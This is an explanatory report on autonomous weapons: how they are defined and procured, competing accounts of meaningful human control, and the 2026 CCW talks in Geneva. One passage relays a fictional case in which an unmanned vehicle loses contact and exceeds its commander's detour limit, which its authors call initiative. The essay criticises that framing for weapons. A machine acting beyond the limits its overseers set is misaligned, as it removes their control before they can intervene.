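# Human control over autonomous weapons and state procurement standards for developers

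## Autonomous weapons, and the people who build, buy and use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Navies have had one kind of autonomous weapon, guns that find and shoot down missiles by themselves, since about 1980.

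Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. A ship's gun, a small drone and a missile can all qualify, with or without artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense classifies its weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives almost the same description as the common one, but adds "identify" to "select and engage". Beforehand, someone loads the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, then chooses the place and time and switches the weapon on. That person may not know which particular target the weapon will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026.

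The operator of a remotely piloted drone still has that knowledge. The drone may fly itself to the battlefield, but a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and orders the shot.

Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. Project Maven, a US programme, uses computer vision to mark objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. The international lawyer Aurel Sari writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that at least one human decision comes between such software and the use of force, whereas an autonomous weapon applies the force itself and so comes under the law on weapons. The distinction is less clear in practice, because automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming the software's proposals.

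How broadly to define autonomous weapons is still disputed. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual wording covers missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines. Read literally, it would also include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. Narrower definitions have worse faults. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. It has since replaced that wording. Other scholars would require that the machine can change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, while in use. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition would rule out lawful autonomous weapons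 before any legal debate. They keep the broad wording and specify, case by case, which tasks the machine performs and against what targets. This seems the right approach to questions of human control, because two weapons with the same label can leave very different tasks to their operators.

### One attack, step by step

NATO doctrine divides a planned attack into six phases and has a faster sequence for targets that appear unexpectedly. Both can be summarised in five steps: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. For example, the target might be an enemy air-defence radar on a truck.

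An aircraft or a listening post picks up the radar's emissions. Analysts then identify the object, locate it, work out what it does for the enemy, and check how recent and reliable their information is. Officers and legal advisers establish that the radar is a lawful target and that their orders allow the attack. They also weigh the likely harm to civilians and rank the radar against other targets, and a commander approves the strike. Before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the approved target. Afterwards someone examines the damage and decides whether to strike again.

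"Selecting a target" is a long process of narrowing down candidates. Sari finds automation at every stage, though no existing system runs the whole sequence. A weapon in the field performs only the last part, matching what it senses against a profile that people gave it.

Three phrases describe the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, a person identifies and chooses the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only those, though it may steer itself during the strike. A human *on the loop* monitors a weapon that finds, identifies and fires on targets by itself, and can halt the attack. A human *out of the loop* acts before the weapon is activated and perhaps again when the attack is assessed, but has no part in between. The Pentagon bases its approval rules on these categories, and its definition of autonomous weapons includes those with a human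 on the loop.

### Three weapons and their operators

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. The US Navy developed it, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. Sailors activate the gun under set parameters, and a sailor who watches it and can stop it is said to be "on the loop". Britain argued in 2018 that such a weapon detects targets within limits set by its controller but does not select them. Few people object to the Phalanx, whether or not they think it selects targets, because guns like it have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with hardly any civilians.

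Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Its operators launch it into an area they have defined. From then on, it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any match, all without human involvement. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but it does not count as autonomous when its crew fires it at one radar they have already identified, because the crew, rather than the missile, selected the target.

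The third kind of weapon exists because of radio jamming. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video link and marks a vehicle on the screen. If the link then fails, onboard software holds the aim and completes the approach. The pilot has already found and identified the target and decided to attack it, so under the US categories this is a semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), a newspaper report of November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross reasons similarly that when artificial intelligence handles navigation, the decision to attack stays with the operator so long as the operator picks the target and orders the shot.

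| Step | Phalanx gun | Harpy munition | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Machine, within an area that people set | Pilot |
| Identify | Machine, within set parameters | Machine, from a signature library | Pilot |
| Decide | Crew in general, by activating it; machine for each target | Launch crew in general; machine for each radar | Pilot |
| Strike | Machine; crew can halt it | Machine | Machine, once the link fails |
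| Assess | Machine | People, by other means | People, by other means |

A small change in software could move the drone into another column. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Norway's delegate gave examples of a specific target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate or a particular convoy on a particular road, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). The definition excludes a weapon that people send against such a target, but it covers one that chooses within a category such as "enemy vehicles". The chair confirmed the distinction later that week, in a session that was also transcribed automatically, and added that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. So a drone that completes its dive on the tank its pilot marked is outside the definition, but it is covered if it can look for a different tank when the first has driven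 off and its users let it do so.

Delegates also argued about the interval between the pilot's choice and the impact. Israel's representative said the essential question is who determines the target. Norway's representative wanted people to have determined the circumstances of the engagement as well. Singapore's objected that people can only anticipate those circumstances. The interval can matter a great deal because a soldier who throws down his weapon and surrenders during it gains legal protection at that moment, but a pilot without a link to the weapon cannot call off the dive.

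Outsiders can rarely tell which of these arrangements was used in a given strike. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. A manufacturer's description of what a drone can do is also weak evidence of how a unit used it.

### The law of attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs all of these weapons. Three of its rules matter most.

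- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

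These duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they fight for. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a December draft by the group of government experts conducting the Geneva talks, says that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Machines cannot hold these duties because a duty needs someone who can understand it, choose to obey it and answer for breaking it, and machines, as Lundgren and Wood put it, only execute processes.

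The crew that launches a Harpy has checked a category of target, radars with certain signatures, but not the particular radar that the munition will find. The Red Cross suggests that users must finish verifying before launch. Sari argues that they cannot, because the duty to verify concerns the actual object about to be hit and continues until the weapon has found it. The judgment on proportionality must also wait, since it presupposes a military target. If Sari is right, the weapon carries out part of the checking for which people remain answerable, and the quality of that checking depends on whoever designed, tested and bought the weapon.

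The Geneva text offers little to the people who build autonomous weapons. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these weapons. The version that states adopted in September 2026 drops the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The rules reach engineers mainly through the states that buy their weapons.

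### From military need to fielded weapon

The order of events is much the same across countries, though offices and titles differ. If an army keeps losing drones to jamming, for example, commanders report the problem, the military staff or the defence ministry decides whether it warrants a programme, and the legislature approves the funding.

Officers and technical staff then turn the need into a written requirement with figures for range, weight, price and accuracy. Somebody has to specify whether a drone that loses its link should carry on to the vehicle the pilot marked, search for another, or break off. Senior officers or ministry officials approve the document. Omissions are hard to repair later, because bidders price what the requirement lists and testers check the drone against it.

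The procurement office publishes a tender, companies decide whether to bid and with what design, and officials compare the bids and choose a winner. Both sides then sign a contract. A contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit public money, normally signs for the US government. The contract makes the requirement binding, and it can also specify who may alter the software and what the buyer may use it for. During development, the company's engineers choose sensors, training data, matching thresholds and the layout of the operator's screen, while the state's programme manager accepts or refuses changes.

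Testing usually begins at the company and moves to government testers. Military lawyers examine whether the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must break off or seek the operator's input, and a drone with no link to its operator can only break off. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

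The ministry or the head of the service decides whether to field a weapon. For certain autonomous weapons, the Pentagon also requires a senior review, according to the Congressional Research Service. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. The first two must approve it again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Once the weapon is fielded, commanders decide where, when and against what to activate it.

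### Who can enforce which rule

Rules of several kinds bear on this chain, and they differ most in who can act on a breach.

A treaty binds the states that have joined it. If one breaks it, other states can protest, impose sanctions or sue where an international court has jurisdiction, and courts can try individuals for war crimes. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The September text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether the result will be binding. Even the general treaty rules do not all apply to every state. Türkiye stated for the record in Geneva that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out the duties of attackers, and that it would conduct legal reviews of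 weapons only as its own obligations require.

Courts, prosecutors and legislatures enforce national law. In the United States, Congress has used statutes mostly to obtain information. The Pentagon must report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must notify Congress when it waives the senior review. Those statutes do not themselves set how much control a person must have over these weapons.

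The directive that addresses the human role is internal government policy. Superiors enforce it on subordinates, and the department that wrote it can rewrite it but must tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. Outsiders generally cannot sue over a breach.

Contract terms bind the buyer and the seller. A ministry can reject a delivery or withhold payment, and a company can sue or, if the terms allow, stop its service. A civilian injured by the weapon is not a party to the contract and ordinarily has no claim under it. A voluntary code depends on the company or industry group that adopted it for enforcement. An association may expel a member, and employees, investors and customers can apply pressure, but a court will seldom have anything to enforce until a buyer puts the promise in a contract or a legislature makes it law.

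## What meaningful human control requires

### Where the phrase came from

The standard of meaningful human control requires people to keep enough knowledge of, influence over and responsibility for an attack, but how much is enough remains disputed. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons.

In 2011 the British defence ministry wrote that only a small technical step was needed to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law. In 2013 the government promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the group Article 36, commented on the gap between these statements. The group pointed out that somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so promising "human control" without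 defining it rules out nothing.

The group wanted meaningful control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. One attack could include several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

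Nothing in this list requires a person to watch the weapon until it reaches the target. Article 36 knew of the argument that sailors control an automatic gun because they understand its sensor and limit where and for how long it operates, but it complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set such limits.

The group Article 36 can be confused with the treaty provision of the same name. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the source of the duty to review new weapons for legality. Governments conduct these "Article 36 reviews", and the campaigners have no part in them. The group's own publications use the term in both senses. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016), a list of briefing papers, includes one on "Article 36 reviews".

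### What operators need to know

Other campaigners soon asked for more. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members included Article 36's staff, said that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) objected that even a weapon as simple as a thrown rock cannot be recalled, and that armies have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. Because the conduct of war has rarely met this standard, it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

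The two analysts compared the campaigners' statements with the way armed forces use weapons today, and arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers design and test the weapon, and the armed forces train its operators, so that those operators can control it effectively.

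The amount of information a person needs to exercise control varies. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and depends entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still call this control, because the pilot combines the data with knowledge of the missile and the situation and judges whether to fire. They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without judging whether to fire.

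People can also divide the work. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who approved it, so long as each of them answers for their own part.

The third component extends the standard to the weapon's development and testing. An officer can know only about errors that someone has measured, and an operator sees only the information that the designers chose to display. The first two components therefore depend on work completed months or years before the attack.

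Horowitz and Scharre did not settle whether meaningful human control is a new legal duty or a way of meeting existing ones. Their think tank, CNAS (2015), also left this open, telling the Geneva meeting that April that it was not taking a position on whether the concept was useful or necessary. If control is a separate duty, a weapon that reliably complies with existing law would still be unlawful without it, whereas if control is only a means of complying, that weapon needs nothing further.

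### Who answers for the machine's mistake

Much of the demand for control comes from a worry about blame, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. He considered a case in which a weapon that has learned part of its behaviour kills surrendering soldiers. The programmers could not have foreseen this and had warned the army about the weapon's limits. The commander who sent the weapon did not choose those victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

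Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines it as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Horowitz and Scharre point to a real case that resembles it. Early in the Iraq war, in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

Some critics deny that the gap exists. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that a hierarchy of people and a series of human decisions always lead up to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Lawyers instead assign responsibility to the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is legally the conduct of the state, whether a person or a machine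 performed the act. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has similarly proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm because no individual may have had the intent that a crime requires.

State responsibility might give victims somebody to claim against, but it does not answer Sparrow's objection, which was about individuals. The chain of decisions does not fully answer it either, because it shows only that people took part, and they may have had a good excuse. An officer may have trusted a test report that was wrong, and the engineer who wrote it may never have learned where the army meant to use the weapon. Sparrow seems to have been wrong that a responsibility gap is unavoidable, but one can certainly occur, and whether it does depends largely on who knew what before the launch.

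### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a theory of control meant to close the gap in advance. They based it on an older theory from the philosophy of free will. As Liu and Xu (2025) summarise that theory in *Human-controllable AI*, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned these two elements into conditions for machines.

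**Tracking** requires a system's actions to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking means that the machine's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons and changes when those reasons change, which is a more abstract relation than the causal connection a joystick gives its operator.

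**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

Suppose a launch officer sends a loitering munition like the Harpy to attack a truck-mounted air-defence radar. The munition has the radar's signature in its library and flies over a 20-by-20-kilometre area of desert for one hour.

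One can check tracking by changing one relevant fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the truck carries a weather radar with a different signal, the munition finds no match and does not dive. To that extent, its behaviour follows the officer's reason for attacking, which is that this type of radar threatens her side's aircraft. But if a family has camped beside the truck, the signal is the same and the munition still dives, so by itself it does not respond to the strongest reason against the attack.

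The officer can make up for part of this, because the condition applies to people and machine together. She chose the desert because a reconnaissance flight found nobody living there, and she chose one hour because nobody could drive in from the nearest road in that time. If both assumptions hold, her plan takes account of civilians whom the munition cannot detect. The same plan would fail to do so over a town or with six hours in the air. A strict reader might object that she has only made the problem unlikely, and that true tracking would need a way to stop the dive if a family appeared.

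Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what the officer knows. She has seen how often other radars matched the library in tests, understands that the munition cannot detect people, and accepts that she will be accountable for the strike. This satisfies the condition, even though she will never see the target.

Suppose a contractor updates the library and nobody tells the officer's unit. The contractor's engineer understands the new matching rules but knows nothing about the desert, while the officer knows the desert but has an outdated understanding of how matching works. Neither of them understands what this munition will do in this place, so tracing fails on the usual reading.

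### A button without control

A human decision immediately before the strike does not guarantee either condition. For example, a different munition, with a camera and image-recognition software, might misclassify an ambulance because it has a high, square body like the army trucks in the training images. The munition sends its operator a cropped picture, the words "hostile vehicle" and a confidence score of 0.94. With ten seconds to decide and standing orders to approve anything above 0.9, the operator approves the strike.

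Under the American categories, this is a weapon with a human in the loop. But a real army truck would have received the same score, and the operator would still have pressed the button. Nothing in the process depends on whether the truck actually belongs to an army, so the system fails the tracking condition.

Tracing also fails, because no one who contributed to the result understood enough to be responsible for it. The operator cannot say what 0.94 means. The commander set the threshold at 0.9 because the manufacturer recommended it. The manufacturer's engineer derived that figure from pictures taken in another country and never heard how the army was using it. The radar munition, which had no such button, came closer to meaningful control.

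In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an account, set close to the present, in which a commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner country's software at 02:47. The software gives a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer. The commander has met none of the analysts who spent sixteen hours observing the target. The commander rescues the decision by using the time to ask whose legal standard applies and then to put an improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff, although no procedure required either question.

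Article 36 insisted from early on that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt, and it told British parliamentarians so (Article 36, 2015). *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the main reasons why an operator's presence is not enough. The system supplies limited information, leaves little time and can bias the choice by the way it presents the options. Experiments are needed to measure how often operators catch a machine's errors.

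### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It proposed two prohibitions and a set of limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini trace this call to the committee's humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*.

The first prohibition would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would cover weapons that target people, a proposal that Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) also records. States would permit the remaining autonomous weapons only with limits on the kinds of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

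In practice, these rules would achieve much of what the two philosophical conditions require. Nobody can properly understand an unpredictable weapon, so the first prohibition removes the weapons most likely to fail the tracing condition. Limits on place and time make an officer choose carefully where and when to use a weapon.

The ban on targeting people goes further. It would exclude a munition that searches for soldiers by body shape, however accurate, but not the radar munition, even though its strike may kill the radar's crew. One argument for this distinction is that an air-defence radar remains a military object whatever its crew does, whereas a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor would have to recognise this from a gesture or posture. The other is the ethical argument that a person's death should follow from someone's decision about that person rather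 than from a match with a profile.

### "Too vague to build to"

An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "meaningful human control" how many seconds to give the operator, or even what people are supposed to control. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that speakers had dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so that some meant control over the weapon system and others meant control over its critical functions. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the term could become an empty platitude. A decade later, Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition, and the Geneva talks have turned to other wording.

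Defenders can reply that the law of war already contains open-ended standards. Commanders have to apply the rule on proportionality even though, as Article 36 observed, nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes "excessive".

The standard can also be broken into parts. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's university, proposes to assess a system by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography translate readily into a timer and a boundary on a map. *Meaningful human control* (2021) takes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and looks for properties that developers can act on. The resulting requirements would differ from weapon to weapon. For the radar munition, they might be a maximum flight time, a geographical limit that the software enforces, a measured rate of false matches and a rule that no library update takes effect until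 the unit has trained on it.

The objection therefore applies to the phrase "meaningful human control" but not to the concept. A contract that used only the phrase would give testers nothing to check, so somebody has to translate it into testable requirements before the ministry invites bids.

Nayak and colleagues try to measure human control over autonomous cyber weapons with a single score. They rate the weapons from 0 to 1 on how far the state deploying them can understand them, predict them, override them, intervene in time and audit them afterwards. The score is the sum of these ratings, weighted 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 respectively. Eleven documented operations score between 0.19 and 0.66. The pass mark rises with the likelihood that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that likelihood is 85 per cent.

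They describe the weights as a design choice. A weapon that nobody can recall gets zero for override, so even with full marks on everything else it totals 0.70 and fails. If override counted for 0.10 and the other weights rose in proportion, the weapon would total 0.90 and pass, because the same formula would put the pass mark at about 0.86. The weight given to override therefore determines whether a weapon that nobody can recall can count as controlled, the question Horowitz and Scharre disputed with the campaigners in 2015.

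High scores on other dimensions can also hide a weak override, so Nayak and colleagues want each dimension checked separately. Their only passing system, a hypothetical one, scored 0.91, but it scored between 0.80 and 0.82 when a language model applied the same rubric in three runs. Scoring control also makes sense only if control comes in degrees, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) finds the 2018 theory unclear on whether it does.

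### "Control lies in planning and command"

Other critics think the debate has focused on the wrong moment. In a planned air strike, people settle most questions before the pilot takes off. In a 2019 article summarised by Nayak and colleagues, Merel Ekelhof argued that people exercise control throughout this targeting process rather than in the single moment of firing.

This is a persuasive description of how armed forces work, and the better accounts of meaningful control accept it. The launch officer in the desert exercised nearly all her control beforehand. But a plan contains only the facts planners had when they made it. If Sari is right that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found its target, planning cannot fully satisfy that duty. A long process also makes it easy for each participant to assume that somebody else checked. The tracing condition guards against this by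 requiring at least one person who actually understood.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, and argue that this defeats the purpose of autonomy. Jamming breaks the overseer's link to the system, constant communication gives the enemy a target, and waiting for a human sacrifices the machine's speed. They would extend mission command to machines. Many Western armies say they follow this doctrine, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the aim.

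Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional worked example that involves no weapon. An unmanned ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly concealed one, ordering the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's request for guidance does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this when contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as disciplined initiative.

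The episode would look different with a warhead in place of the wounded soldier. If a weapon loses contact and exceeds its limits because its software infers that the commander would agree, it may kill someone before the commander hears of it, and later approval cannot undo the death. Mission command among people also depends on subordinates who have their own legal duties and can refuse an order or stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of its commander's intent.

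They also criticize a narrower idea than meaningful human control. Article 36's original list and Horowitz and Scharre's components do not require constant supervision, and Horowitz and Scharre expressly accept weapons that nobody can recall. The insistence that commanders state purposes and limits in advance remains useful.

Devitt, who was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human command", meant something more restrictive by it. She proposed advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would accept. A commander would set out beforehand which bounded actions a system may take in which situations. This version seems safer for weapons because it leaves less for the software to infer.

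### "A more accurate machine could spare civilians"

The most serious moral objection to requiring human control is that it might lead to more deaths. People in combat are tired and frightened, and they misidentify things. If a machine made fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem a further requirement would solve if a weapon can already satisfy every rule of the law of war. They also doubt that states would adopt a definition excluding weapons that make civilian casualties less likely.

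Article 36 argued as early as its 2013 paper that rules such as proportionality have no solution for software to find. In the group's view, applying them requires a moral judgement by someone who could break the rule but chooses to follow it, and the law's authority rests on people repeatedly making that choice. The argument is a serious one about proportionality but weaker on distinction, because whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus has a right answer, and a machine may be better at finding it. The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters.

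A more practical reply is that testers measure a weapon's error rate only in the conditions they try. Snow, smoke or a new kind of camouflage can change that rate, so someone has to notice when the weapon has left the conditions in which it performed well. This need grows as an army relies more on the weapon's accuracy. A software fault can also recur in every munition of the same type, whereas one gunner's misjudgement usually affects one target. Horowitz and Scharre mention the danger that a failing autonomous weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets.

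Weapons can provide some of this benefit while people still choose the targets. In 2018, Australian researchers proposed "minimally-just autonomy", which The Cove describes as an ethical floor. The weapon would learn to recognise and avoid protected objects and people signalling surrender. In the ambulance case, such software would have blocked the strike that the operator approved. If it blocked a strike wrongly, the usual result would be that a lawful target escaped.

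The accuracy argument is hardest to answer when nobody could decide in time, as with missiles closing on a ship. For such cases, Article 36 asked the British government in 2013 to define what the sensor may treat as a target, and where and for how long it may operate.

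## What governments have agreed about human control

On 4 September 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed that people must exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons so that their use complies with the law. They did not agree on how much control this requires, and the text is not legally binding.

### How the expert group works

The parties set up their expert group in 2016, after three years of informal meetings. Any of the 128 parties can take part, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaigners attend as observers. The chair held an online consultation for these observers in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

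From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for thirty days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty protocol or a political declaration, so states that want a treaty and states that oppose one could work on the same draft.

The group decides by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of the 128 parties can block a decision by formally objecting. This favours states that would be content with no agreement, because they lose little by objecting, while states that want rules have to keep offering concessions. The pressure is greatest on the last night of a session. In an automatically transcribed meeting of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate recalled the end of the 2023 session. At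 one or two in the morning, delegates were being asked whether they could live with each passage, and they "ended up deleting almost everything from the report".

Consensus also allows a state to accept a text while declaring its own interpretation. Hours before the adoption in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that each "must" in the text reflected only a state's existing duties. It added, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. No state objected to the text, but its adoption does not show that all states interpret it the same way.

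### From eleven principles to a draft

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, its first substantial product. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should assess risks during design and testing. One principle deals directly with the human role, but an engineer could not derive a specification from it. Under that principle, interaction between people and machines at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure that its use complies with the law, and the right amount of interaction depends on the operational context and the weapon.

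The 2023 report was somewhat more concrete, despite the deletions. It called on states to ensure compliance throughout a weapon's life cycle (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023) and, when necessary, to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

In den Bosch introduced his "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised after each round of talks. By March 2026 its central standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He had asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The newsletter also reports that the United States, whose own standard requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and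 does not mention control, objected to the phrase. Campaigners noticed that the word "meaningful" was missing from the Geneva phrase. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event alongside the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What the elements require

In the final week the phrase changed again, to "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the new order because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In the new version "human" describes only the judgement. Portugal objected that control must be human by nature. Britain answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs, so long as people make the judgements the law requires. Greece preferred the old wording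 but accepted the new one because the draft specified that people exercise the control.

The clauses on the human role form a sequence.

Autonomous weapons must be used within the law, but delegates disagreed about which law. Bangladesh and Panama wanted wording that covered human rights law, while Israel warned against importing duties from other legal regimes. On the last full day, the chair aligned this clause with the CCW's preamble, which refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, but Human Rights Watch describes the adopted text as limited to international humanitarian law. A week later, when In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory committee, he used the preamble's wider phrase for the control requirement, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The two descriptions may refer to different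 paragraphs.

The draft that delegates debated that week allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, and required them to determine that the weapon's anticipated effects would comply with the law. Some delegations wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and contradicted the idea of autonomy. The Red Cross said that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. New Zealand and the Red Cross also worried that an officer could satisfy the clause by making the required determination and then not acting on it.

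**Context.** A separate clause lists circumstances that people take into account. Britain explained that these circumstances determine how people apply the control measures. A weapon over open sea may therefore need different limits from one over a suburb, even under the same rule.

The final week's draft had four groups of control measures. One group enabled users to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. The Red Cross pointed out that the draft contained no figures, such as a maximum area or flight time. It wanted negotiators to restore two limits from earlier versions. The first would have limited the number of engagements. The second would have allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and air-defence radars, and not those that become targets through their use or location, such as a school where soldiers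 are sleeping. Manufacturers could easily have implemented the second limit, because it determines which target profiles they may load. The Red Cross considered all four groups compulsory, with details that vary from case to case. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together.

In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the measures against risk depend on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An earlier draft had asked states to ensure that people do understand them. The chair changed this on 3 September, explaining in a session transcribed by the United Nations that understanding is difficult to ensure. The difference matters to the person who launches the weapon, because a manufacturer can make a munition understandable by documenting it well, but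 the launch officer may never receive the document.

The desert radar strike described earlier would probably satisfy these clauses, because the officer controls the munition indirectly and has judged its effects beforehand. The clauses may not cover the operator who approved the strike on an ambulance, because a munition that cannot fire without approval falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the approval is only a formality.

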